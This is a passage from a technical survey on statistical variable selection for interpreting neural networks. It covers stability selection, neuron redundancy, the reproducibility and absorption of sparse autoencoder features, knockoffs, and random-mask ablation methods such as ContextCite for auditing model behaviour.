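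The lasso's advantage therefore depends on using coordinates in which few features are relevant. In Ng's guarantee for the lasso penalty, the number of examples required grows logarithmically with the total number of features but as a power of the number of relevant ones, so the logarithm doesn't help when every coordinate is relevant. A layer with arbitrary axes lacks the sparsity that the lasso assumes.

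Rotationally invariant methods can do worse than methods that treat coordinates separately even when there are more observations than coordinates. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for n observations of d normally distributed inputs, of which s affect the probability of a yes-or-no response. Rotationally invariant methods have an excess loss of at least the order of (d − 1)/n, while a simple method that treats coordinates separately achieves (s log d)/n. With d = 4,096 and s = 3, and leaving constants aside, these are 4,095/n and 25/n.

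The gap comes from the randomness of the yes-or-no responses. If the true probabilities are used instead, and there are more observations than coordinates, a rotationally invariant method can recover the weights exactly. This suggests that an auditor who can read a model's probability of refusing should use that as the response, rather than whether the model refused on one occasion.

### Redundant neurons

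The coordinates in the spread example are independent, so a model that lacks nine tenths of them loses nine tenths of the response. But real layers are often highly redundant. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) studied the last layer before the output in image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They trained a linear classifier for a new task on randomly chosen neurons from that layer and compared it with one trained on the whole layer. When the task was to sort pictures into the ten classes of CIFAR10, using 20% of the 2,048 neurons in this layer of ResNet50 gave an accuracy within 5% of the whole layer's.

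The next table gives the share of neurons that they could discard at random and still keep 90% of the full layer's accuracy.

| Network | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR10 (10 classes) | Pets (37 classes) | CIFAR100 (100 classes) | Flowers (102 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 90% | 50% | 20% |
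| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 95% | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 95% | 80% | 80% |

Redundancy depends on the task as well as the network. ResNet50 could lose 90% of its neurons on the pets dataset but only 20% on the flowers dataset. Different random subsets of neurons of the same size gave almost the same accuracy, so the useful information was spread across many neurons. Redundancy fell when Nanda and colleagues retrained ResNet50 with a narrower last layer. With only eight neurons in that layer, the network needed about 90% of them. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, hardly changed the redundancy at any strength.

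A small change to the spread example reproduces this pattern. Suppose each of the 4,096 coordinates is the concept plus independent noise with nine times the concept's variance. One coordinate then explains 10% of the concept's variance, a random 410 explain 97.9%, and the whole layer explains 99.8%. Every subset of 410 is equally good, so the selection frequencies are flat, as they were in the original example, where every subset was equally bad. Here thousands of near-substitutes split the vote, as the three blood pressure readings did.

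Nanda and colleagues also found that random neurons did clearly better than random projections, which are random weighted combinations of all the neurons. If a layer's neurons were arbitrary directions, the two should do about equally well, so the neurons in these layers seem to be somewhat better than arbitrary. But choosing the best neurons matters little when almost any fifth of them is enough.

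The small loss of accuracy also fell unevenly across classes. As Nanda and colleagues dropped neurons, a few classes lost much of their accuracy while others lost little. A subset of neurons that predicts a model's behaviour well on average may therefore predict a rare behaviour poorly, and the rare behaviour may be the one that matters to an auditor.

### Irrelevant coordinates that are not alike

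The original bound for stability selection requires irrelevant variables to be interchangeable. Even if a layer has coordinates that are irrelevant to a response, they are unlikely to meet this requirement. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes outlier dimensions, a few coordinates of the residual stream with unusual values. Switching them off considerably worsens a model's performance, and their size is strongly correlated with how often a token (a word or piece of a word) appeared in training.

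That correlation is enough to cause false selections. If a model refuses questions about dangerous chemicals, and those questions contain many rare words, an outlier dimension that tracks rarity will be correlated with refusals on every half of the data, even if it plays no part in them. Most other irrelevant coordinates have no such correlation. If the analyst also leaves the columns on their original scales, the lasso will select the outliers even more often. Shah and Samworth's version of the bound would not count these outliers as errors, because the lasso selects them often.

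Outliers seem to come partly from the training algorithm. The widely used algorithm Adam adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, using running averages of that parameter's past gradients. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found that these averages produce the outliers, and that computing them in rotated coordinates almost eliminates the outliers. Adam therefore makes some coordinates special even where the architecture does not, but those coordinates don't necessarily stand for concepts. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) tested this on small matrix problems. Rotating the coordinates changed the matrix Adam learned by about a third of its size, but left the result of plain gradient descent unchanged apart from rounding. Over twelve problems, Adam was no better on average at recovering the right answer in the original coordinates than in the rotated ones.

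### Tokens from the same text

Suppose an auditor records a layer's activations on 200 texts of 500 tokens each. The resulting table has 100,000 rows, one per token, but they are far from independent. All the tokens in a text share its topic, language and author, and a language model computes each token's activations partly from the tokens before it. If some quantity has a correlation of 0.1 between any two tokens in the same text, its average over the 100,000 rows is only about as precise as an average over 2,000 independent ones.

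Stability selection is especially sensitive to this because its bound relies on the two halves of the data being independent. If the auditor splits the tokens at random, both halves contain parts of all 200 texts, so a coordinate that happens to match the response in these texts will match it in both halves. In the extreme case, none of the 4,096 coordinates is relevant, but every half selects the same 41 for this reason. With a threshold of 0.9, the bound on the expected number of false selections is about 0.5, but the procedure makes 41.

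The auditor can fix this by putting each text entirely in one half or the other. If the texts are independent draws, the halves are independent too. The auditor then has 200 independent observations instead of 100,000, and will therefore find fewer relevant variables. Prompts written from a shared template also need to stay together in one half, because they differ in only a few words.

### Where neurons do carry concepts

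Some sets of coordinates are not arbitrary, because most networks contain element-wise nonlinearities, functions that act on each coordinate separately. The simplest, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). In the axes at 45° used earlier, (1, −1) becomes (0, √2), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and converting back gives (1, −1). The change of axes no longer cancels, so a rotated network would behave differently.

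*Toy Models of Superposition* calls such coordinates a privileged basis. Training is more likely to line up concepts with individual neurons in a privileged basis, though superposition works against this. In the image classifier InceptionV1, some neurons clearly detect curves, while many others each respond to several unrelated things.

Each layer of a transformer has a block called an MLP, which computes neurons (privileged coordinates) with a nonlinearity and then multiplies them by a matrix to produce its output (non-privileged coordinates). In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the coordinates before and after this multiplication in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The task was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". They ranked coordinates by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the top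 ones, and fixed all the others at their average values.

Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. With a better way of estimating effects, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's choices almost perfectly. Arora and colleagues suggest that the nonlinearity is responsible. The matrix also spreads each neuron's signal over many output coordinates, much as the rotation does in the example. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites similar findings, including small sets of neurons that do arithmetic by rules of thumb, such as detecting the range a number falls in.

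These results show that a behaviour can depend on only a few coordinates if the analyst chooses the right place in the network. They don't show that stability selection would find those coordinates, because Arora and colleagues used gradients to estimate each neuron's effect on the output, whereas stability selection normally relies only on correlations. Subject-verb agreement is also much simpler than most behaviours that concern an auditor.

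*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that a neuron's meaning depends on how strongly it is active. Judged only by their strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as the features of transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP using a few active features at a time. Over the full range of activations, neurons were clearly harder to interpret. Many transcoder features were near-copies of single neurons. In the late layers of Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, these copies made up 58% to 83% of all feature activations, though they were much rarer in early layers.

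A neuron can predict a concept very well yet respond most strongly to something else, which is a risk for anyone who selects neurons by how well they predict. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for detectors of 1,500 bigrams, which are particular pairs of adjacent words. The neurons detected them with an average score of 0.988, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But the text that activated each selected unit most contained the right bigram for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, which has many more neurons because it is a mixture of specialised subnetworks, the figure for neurons was 20.1%.

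In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 scored high on fidelity but low on stability. Fidelity is how well the candidate units, in this case neurons, reconstruct the activations. Stability here means that different units and combinations of units remain distinguishable, not that the results hold up under resampling. Units are distinguishable if the largest overlap between any two is below 1/(2K − 1), where K is the number active at once. With K = 50, the limit is about 0.01.

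Fidelity is high because the coordinates of a vector reproduce it exactly. The low stability is more informative, but it partly reflects how many neurons are active at once, because a large K makes the condition very strict. Shabalin and Piotrowski avoided this problem by keeping only about 50 of the most active neurons for each token, so the two studies do not really conflict. Selecting raw coordinates is most likely to work for strongly active MLP neurons in later layers and least likely to work for the residual stream.

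### Sampling directions instead of coordinates

If the coordinates are arbitrary, an ensemble can draw random directions. Cannings and Samworth (2015), in *Random-projection ensemble classification*, proposed the following method for two classes:

1. Draw B₁ groups of B₂ random projections. Each projection reduces the p variables to k weighted combinations, with all directions equally likely.
2. Train a classifier, such as nearest neighbours, on each projected data set and estimate its error.
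3. Keep the best projection in each group.
4. Let the B₁ kept classifiers vote, with a threshold chosen from the data instead of fixed at one half.

This is close to RaSE, but it uses projections instead of subsets. Cannings and Samworth recommend 500 groups of 50 projections. *Random projections* (2019), a later review, notes that the ensemble benefits from diverse projections, just as Breiman's random forests benefit from diverse trees.

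The main assumption is that the best possible classifier depends only on some k combinations of the variables. These combinations can be in any direction, so a concept spread over a whole layer satisfies the assumption just as one in a single coordinate does. Under this assumption, Cannings and Samworth bounded the error by terms that depend on the sample size, the number of projections and k, but not explicitly on p, the number of variables.

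They tested the method on the same exclusive-or clusters that Tian and Feng later used for RaSE, with 100 variables. The lowest achievable error was 4.5%. With 1,000 observations, projections to five dimensions and a classifier with curved boundaries, the ensemble's error was 8.8%, compared with 43.3% for a random forest and 50.1% for logistic regression with the lasso penalty. With only 50 observations, the ensemble's error was 39.3%. In a second problem, they randomly rotated a sparse difference between two classes. With 50 observations, the ensemble's error was 8.1%, compared with 11.1% for the random forest and 11.4% for the lasso penalty. They did not report results without the rotation, so we can't tell how much of the gap it caused.

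Because all directions are equally likely, the ensemble is rotationally invariant when its base classifier is, so Ng's theorem applies to it. It performs just as well when a concept is spread across many coordinates, but it can't take advantage of a concept that sits in one. Cannings and Samworth found it ineffective on images of the digits 4 and 9 with 5,000 variables, most of them zero in any one image. With 1,000 observations, its error was about 9.4%, compared with 4.5% for a linear support vector machine. They explain that a random projection destroys the pattern of zeros.

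The number of projections needed also grows with the number of variables, p. When p = 100, a random projection to five dimensions captures on average 5% of a given direction, and the best of 50 captures about 13%. When p = 4,096, the best of 50 captures about 0.35%. Voting can still combine many weak classifiers, but choosing the best projection in each group helps much less. Cannings and Samworth expected this difficulty when p is in the thousands, and suggested using projections that each select a few of the original variables, which amounts to drawing random subsets again. The theory then requires the relevant directions to line up with the coordinates.

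The ensemble also doesn't produce a list of selected variables. Every kept projection mixes all the coordinates, so the 500 classifiers use combinations that nobody has named. Cannings and Samworth say that interpretability was not their main focus, but suggest ranking the variables by their weights in the kept projections. For a direction spread evenly over a layer, those weights would be as uniform as the selection frequencies.

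## Do sparse autoencoders supply variables that selection can work on?

The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) seem better suited to variable selection than raw activations, because only a few are active on any one input and people can often describe them in words. But a feature's selection frequency is informative only if the feature is a well-defined variable, and many features don't reappear when researchers retrain an SAE on the same data from different initial weights.

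### The training objective

In the standard version, the encoder computes the feature activations z = σ(Wh + b) from the activation vector h, where training sets W and b, and σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction Dz plus λ times the sum of the entries of z. The directions in the dictionary D need a fixed length of 1, because the network could otherwise double D and halve z, lowering the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Newer versions control sparsity differently. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest entries of z and needs no penalty. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and sets the feature's activation to zero when it is below that threshold.

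The dictionary can hold many more features than the layer has coordinates, so concepts in superposition don't have to share a column. The features also don't depend on the layer's arbitrary axes. If a rotation R turns every h into Rh, the dictionary RD with the same z fits exactly as well as D did. So a rotation that hides a concept from the lasso by spreading it over thousands of coordinates makes no difference to the best possible SAE.

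There may be no single best SAE, and if there is one, training may not find it. When the columns are fixed, the lasso's objective is convex, so every local minimum is global. An SAE learns the columns and their activations together, which makes its objective non-convex, so training from different starting points can produce different SAEs.

### Retraining on the same data

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much an SAE's initial weights affect the features it learns. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of the language model Pythia 160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, and changed only the random seed that set the initial weights.

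The features of an SAE have no natural order, so the researchers first paired them across the two SAEs using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

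Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and larger k, and rose with longer training. SAEs with the lasso penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which helps explain why earlier studies of smaller, penalised SAEs had found over 90% agreement.

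Unmatched features were harder to describe on average, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its closest partner in the other SAE, with a similarity of only 0.10, responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. An auditor who used the second SAE could not have selected the first feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

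### The chance that a feature reappears

Comparing two runs shows only whether a feature reappeared once. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on a layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature of one chosen SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a close match. The share with a match estimates the feature's probability of reappearing, with a standard error of at most about five percentage points. The average was about 75%, and most features were near 0% or 100%. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

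These figures look better than those of Paulo and Belrose partly because the test is easier, requiring only the decoder directions to match. The models, layers and dictionary sizes also differ. In one Pythia layer, 47% of 65,536 features were unstable, compared with only 0.5% of 16,384 features in a late layer of Gemma 2 2B.

The type of SAE also mattered. The next table compares four types on the GPT-2 layer at similar sparsity. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k.

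| SAE type | Features active per token | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The types of sparse autoencoder that reconstruct the activations best have the fewest stable features. An analyst who wants to select features might accept a worse reconstruction to get ones that reappear when the autoencoder is retrained.

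Unstable features contribute little to the SAE's performance on average. Removing them harmed reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable features. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Their descriptions more often concerned spelling, such as words that start with "Tro", while stable features more often stood for phrases, grammatical roles or topics. These averages are less reassuring for studying rare behaviour, because a feature that matters only on a few unusual prompts contributes almost nothing to average reconstruction.

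### Recurring subspaces and crowded features

Features can fail to recur across runs even when the region they describe does. If the directions of several concepts all lie in one plane, any two different directions in that plane are enough to reach every point in it, so two SAEs can reconstruct the same activations from different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with artificial 32-dimensional data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. The runs still largely agreed on the plane itself.

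In GPT-2, the directions that best summarised the unstable features of one SAE also summarised those of other SAEs well. This supports the same explanation, but the region has far more dimensions than a plane. By the paper's measure of effective dimension, the unstable features occupy between 450 and 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. A random subspace of 450 dimensions contains, on average, 59% of the squared length of any direction, so learning only that a behaviour depends on this region would narrow an auditor's search very little.

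In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that crowded features were more likely to recur across training seeds. They had expected crowding to make features less stable, because features in a crowded region might replace one another. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia 70M from three seeds, and measured crowding as a feature's average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. A randomly chosen stable feature was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one 82% of the time. The equivalent figure was 61% when features were ranked by how often they were active, and 87% when six such statistics from a single run were combined.

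A crowded feature might only seem to recur because some neighbour in the other dictionary happens to be close. To test this, Lim and colleagues checked whether matched features were active on the same tokens. The median correlation between their activations was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. They suggest that crowded regions may hold important concepts that every run has to represent. The two studies can both be right, since features spread over 450 dimensions need not have close neighbours.

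An auditor with one SAE can use this result to estimate which features would reappear after retraining, without doing more runs. The prediction rule worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it worked only after Lim and colleagues rescaled the six statistics to that model, and then less well. Stability also depended heavily on k. With k = 64, 64% of features matched in both other runs, but with k = 256 only 3% did. Most features in the k = 256 dictionaries were never active, but even among the active ones, only about 16% were stable.

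### More data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activations and compared them with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. By 25 million, reconstruction was generally very close to the reference. Results on other tests, such as whether a single feature can identify a given concept, often did not improve steadily with more data.

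The features themselves converged much more slowly. The table shows the share of features that matched the reference under Paulo and Belrose's strict test, for two kinds of SAE on Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active features over a batch of inputs.

| Activations used in training | BatchTopK | Lasso penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
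| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Many more features pass a looser test. With only 5 million activations, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK SAE's features. But the best available partner can still be a poor match. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the first feature responded to medical words and the second to mathematical expressions and code.

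Even the strict figures may be too favourable, because the two SAEs probably started from the same initial weights. Two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs have the same position in both dictionaries, which would almost never happen by chance. Comparing two full-size runs from different seeds would show how much of the remaining disagreement is due to data. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the amount of training data up to 10 billion tokens on GPT-2, and the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%.

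Ghosh and colleagues also proved that the features of the smaller and larger runs converge if the runs share an objective, the data represent that objective accurately, training approaches its minimum, and every minimum contains the same features. More data mainly helps represent the objective accurately, and cannot make the minimum unique.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic, arguing in *Position* that careful training can make features consistent. Their TopK SAEs reached an average similarity of 0.80 between paired features from different runs. On small artificial problems where the dictionary had the right size, TopK SAEs recovered the true features with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for the standard type. But an average of 0.80 between runs is compatible with the less favourable counts. If 70% of pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.45,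 the average would be 0.80 and 30% of the features would still fail the usual test.

Song and colleagues base their case on a theorem about sparse dictionaries. If no two different combinations of at most k features give the same activation vector, enough suitable data determine the dictionary except for the order and scale of its features. The theorem uses k · C(m, k)² examples for a dictionary of m features, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For m = 16,384 and k = 64 that is about 10³⁶³, so the theorem shows that a unique answer can exist but does not explain what happens in real training.

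### Recurrence and selection frequency

Reappearance probability resembles the selection frequency in stability selection, since both measure how often something turns up in repeated runs. But the procedures differ, so a high value means something different in each.

| | Stability selection | Recurrence of SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| What varies between runs | The half of the data used | The initial weights |
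| Candidates | Columns fixed in advance | Directions learned afresh in each run |
| When two runs agree | They select the same column | They contain directions above a similarity threshold |
| What counts as an error | Selecting a variable unrelated to the response | No agreed definition |
| Guarantee | A limit on the average number of errors, under assumptions | None |

Gerasimov et al. and Lim et al. kept the training data and its order the same in every run (first row). A feature could therefore recur in all 96 SAEs because of a peculiarity of that data, the kind of accident that random halves of the data are meant to expose. Lim et al. acknowledge that a shared order probably makes features easier to match.

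Stability, as Hu and colleagues define it, concerns how distinguishable the directions within one dictionary are, so a high score does not imply that the directions recur across dictionaries. On Gemma 2 2B with text from Wikipedia, JumpReLU SAEs scored 98 out of 100 for stability and TopK SAEs scored 39.

The bound for stability selection doesn't carry over directly to SAEs, because it relies on an irrelevant variable's chance of selection being at most q/p. An SAE's candidates are all the directions in the layer, so p has no natural value. Directions drawn independently at random would almost never match closely between runs. With 8,192 random directions in 512 dimensions, the best match for a given direction typically has a similarity of about 0.17, far below 0.7. But real runs share their data, architecture and objective, and any of these can push them towards the same direction whether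 or not the model uses it.

Estimating the number of false recurrences would require a null model, meaning dictionaries from a setting that has no genuine features but has everything else that could produce matches. Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one of their dictionaries, which kept the arrangement of its features but destroyed any correspondence with the other runs. No rotated pair reached a similarity of 0.7. This rules out accidental matches between unrelated dictionaries, but the rotation also removes matches that come from shared data or a shared objective.

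Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which processes the same text but has learned nothing. Very few of the features were stable, across a wide range of similarity thresholds. Automatic descriptions of the features could still score well, so a convincing description is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. Comparing the random model with a trained one could give an estimated error rate. If 52% of features were stable in the trained model and 2% in the random one, about 4% of the trained model's stable features might be false. This estimate assumes that both models produce false features at the same rate, but their activations may be too different for that.

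Once an SAE is trained, its features are fixed columns, and an analyst can run ordinary stability selection on them. The bound then applies under its usual assumptions, as long as all the tokens of a text stay in the same half of the data. But the result depends on that particular dictionary. Suppose only 40% of retrained SAEs contain a given feature, and the lasso selects it in 95% of the halves when it is present. If the SAE were retrained each time, the feature would be selected about 38% of the time, which is below any threshold the bound allows.

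### Splitting and absorption

Even a feature that recurs in every run may cover only part of a concept. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this using the first letter of a word, which is easy to check. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, they found two features for words that start with L, one responding to a lowercase "l" and the other to a capital "L". This is called feature splitting, and larger dictionaries tend to split concepts further.

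Splitting weakens each column's relation with the response. Suppose a model refuses exactly when a concept is present, which happens in 20% of the prompts. A single feature for the concept has a correlation of 1 with refusal. If the concept splits into m equally common features that are never active together, each has a correlation of

√(0.8/(m − 0.2))

This is 0.67 for two features and 0.29 for ten. Stability selection then needs more data to find each one. When each row of the table is a long text instead of a token, the split features can also become positively correlated, because a text about mathematics often contains both algebra and geometry. The lasso may then choose different features in different half-samples, so each is selected less often.

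Feature absorption is harder to notice. In another SAE for the same model, one feature seemed to mean "starts with S" and was active on most such words, but not on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" was active instead, and it had absorbed part of the direction for the letter S. When Chanin and colleagues removed that part, switching off the "short" feature no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. So the model represented the initial S of "short", but the feature an analyst would have labelled "starts with S" did not show it.

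This arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the general and specific concepts have perpendicular directions f₀ and f₁, each of length 1 and present with strength 1. If every concept has its own feature, the word "short" activates both, and the penalty is 2λ. If the SAE gives "short" a single feature with direction (f₀ + f₁)/√2 and activation √2, it reconstructs the word just as well, and the penalty is 1.41λ. In a toy model with four known features, Chanin and colleagues found that the SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but learned the absorbed version when one occurred only together with another.

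They found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not remove it. Absorption is a problem for selection because the rare exceptions have their own features. If "short" appears in only a few of an auditor's prompts, the lasso will select its feature in few of the halves, and the final list will include "starts with S" but not the exception. Retraining the SAE might not reveal the gap, because the training objective favours absorption in every run.

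### Pooling, ensembles and groups

Features that recur across runs can also be used to build a better dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-copies, kept the 16,384 features that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features, even when built from a modest number of SAEs. Its features were slightly easier to describe, but it did slightly worse on two tests that switch features off. Some features also became less reproducible during the final training, which suggests that directions that differ between runs help reconstruction.

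Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, keep all the features instead. Their "naive bagging" trains several SAEs from different initial weights and averages the reconstructions. Unlike true bagging, it doesn't resample the data. Their "boosting" trains each SAE on the part of the activations that the previous ones failed to reconstruct. In both cases the ensemble is equivalent to one SAE whose dictionary contains all the members' features.

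With eight SAEs on Pythia 160M, stability was 0.73 for naive bagging and 0.68 for boosting, against 0.20 for a single SAE with as many features as the whole ensemble. However, this measure favors ensembles because it averages each feature's highest similarity with any feature in the other four training runs. For naive bagging, those runs contain 32 separate SAEs, so a feature with a 10% chance of appearing in any one SAE has a 97% chance of appearing in at least one of them. With one SAE per run, that chance is only 34%. Bagging therefore raises the score without making any single feature more reproducible.

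The near-copies also cause trouble when someone has to act on a limited number of features. Gadgil and colleagues tried to remove gender information from a classifier of professions by switching off the 20 features most related to gender. None of the methods helped much in distinguishing professors from nurses. Naive bagging scored 0.021, the single large SAE 0.047 and boosting 0.066, on a scale where 0 means no improvement and 1 matches a classifier trained on balanced data. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that bagging did worst because it contained more than 20 similar features. Stability selection on the same dictionary would split its votes among the copies, since eight copies of one feature might each be selected in about an eighth of the runs.

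Grouping the copies would avoid that. Matched features from different SAEs could serve as the clusters in Faletto and Bien's cluster stability selection. The number of SAEs represented in a cluster would also show how reproducible the feature is. The error bounds still would not show whether the clusters correspond to anything the model uses.

Features that recur only as a subspace don't form such clusters, but a similarity measure from Zhang and colleagues could compare them. The measure is trace(P₁P₂), where P₁ and P₂ are the projections onto the subspaces spanned by two sets of variables. In their breast cancer data, two pairs of genes have no gene in common, but each gene in one pair is highly correlated with a gene in the other (0.974 and 0.994). If the genes within each pair are uncorrelated, the similarity is about 1.94 out of 2, whereas a count of shared genes would give 0. Their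 guarantees concern measured variables and a response, and they tested the method only on gene and simulated data. With SAEs, the sets of features compared would have to be small, because a whole dictionary usually spans the entire layer, which would make any two dictionaries look identical.

### Knockoffs on SAE features

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 SAE studies from language processing alone. Yet there seems to be no published application of stability selection to SAE features, and only one of knockoffs.

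Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used an SAE with 32,768 features on Pythia 70M. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation and scored them and their knockoff copies by logistic regression with a lasso penalty. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected 129 features.

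Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious. The conclusion about the rest doesn't follow, because knockoffs limit false selections but don't show that unselected features are irrelevant. A feature can easily go unselected if other features carry the same information. Enkhbayar also treats features that scored below their knockoff copies as misleading, but an irrelevant feature is expected to score below its copy about half the time.

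The guarantee is doubtful because the copies don't share the originals' joint distribution. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, whereas SAE features are zero on many inputs and never negative. The feature with the third-highest score was active on only 5% of the sentences. A normal copy of it would almost never be exactly zero, so the two are easy to tell apart even without the response. Choosing the 512 most active features in advance also excludes rare ones. Because the analysis used one fixed dictionary, its error rate does not account for features that would disappear if the dictionary were retrained.

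The response in this study was the label of the review, so the selected features may play no part in the model's behavior. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that the problem remains when the response is the model's own output. Natural prompts show how the output varies only along the directions in which the activations vary. Changing a feature can move the activations in a new direction, where two models that agree on all the observed prompts may behave differently. Controlling the false discovery rate does not solve this problem, because it concerns the same observed data.

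In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They ranked the features related to this task by a statistical measure of importance. Switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, while switching off the 23rd raised it to 0.403.

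## What can be learned by switching off random subsets of a model's inputs or parts?

An auditor can run a trained model on only some of its input, or with some of its neurons switched off, and see how the output changes. Researchers call switching off a part ablation, and they call the pattern of kept and missing parts in one run a mask. Repeating this with many random masks gives a table with one row per run. Each column records whether a particular part was kept (1) or switched off (0), and the response is the model's output. A regression on this table estimates how much each part contributes. Ho's method and RaSE train a new model for every subset, whereas here each subset requires only one run of an existing model.

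### What random masks restore

In the simplest design, the auditor tosses a separate coin for each part, so the columns are independent even when the parts are closely related. For example, two sentences with the same meaning still have uncorrelated masks. The rows are also independent, and the auditor chooses how many there are.

Switching parts off at random restores conditions that activations usually violate. If switching off a part never changes the output, its column in the mask matrix is a series of coin tosses unrelated to the response or to any other column. All such columns have the same distribution, so the irrelevant parts are exchangeable, as Meinshausen and Bühlmann's bound requires. An auditor could therefore apply stability selection by refitting the lasso on random halves of the masks, without running the model again. But the bound would cover only the masked model's behaviour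 on the prompts tested. It would also be of little use in a network where almost every part changes the output slightly, because few parts would be irrelevant.

Random masks also cover small groups of parts without needing many masks. When a mask keeps each part independently with probability ½, it keeps all of k given parts with probability (1/2)^k, much as Ho's random halves of the variables do. Every other on-off combination of those parts is equally likely.

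Leave-one-out, the alternative of removing one part at a time, can miss parts that can substitute for one another. Suppose a model answers a question correctly (y = 1) or incorrectly (y = 0) depending on which of two sentences, a and b, it receives. The table compares three possible rules. The random-mask score is the average change in y when a sentence is present instead of absent, and the interaction is y(both) − y(only a) − y(only b) + y(neither).

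| The model answers correctly if it receives | Effect of removing one sentence | Random-mask score of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the sentences | None | ½ | −1 |
| Both sentences | Answer lost | ½ | +1 |
| Both sentences or neither | Answer lost | 0 | +2 |

Unlike leave-one-out, random masks give redundant sentences a positive score. But they give the same score to sentences that the model needs together, and they do not detect the last rule, a form of exclusive-or. Only the interaction distinguishes all three rules.

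### ContextCite and its successor

LIME, a method from 2016, already used random masks to explain single predictions of a classifier. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, used them to trace a language model's answer back to sentences in a text supplied with the question:

1. Let the model answer using the full text.
2. Keep each sentence with probability ½ and delete the rest.
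3. Compute the probability p that the model would give its original answer from the shortened text, and convert it to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new masks, then use the lasso to predict the log-odds from the masks. Each sentence's coefficient is its score.

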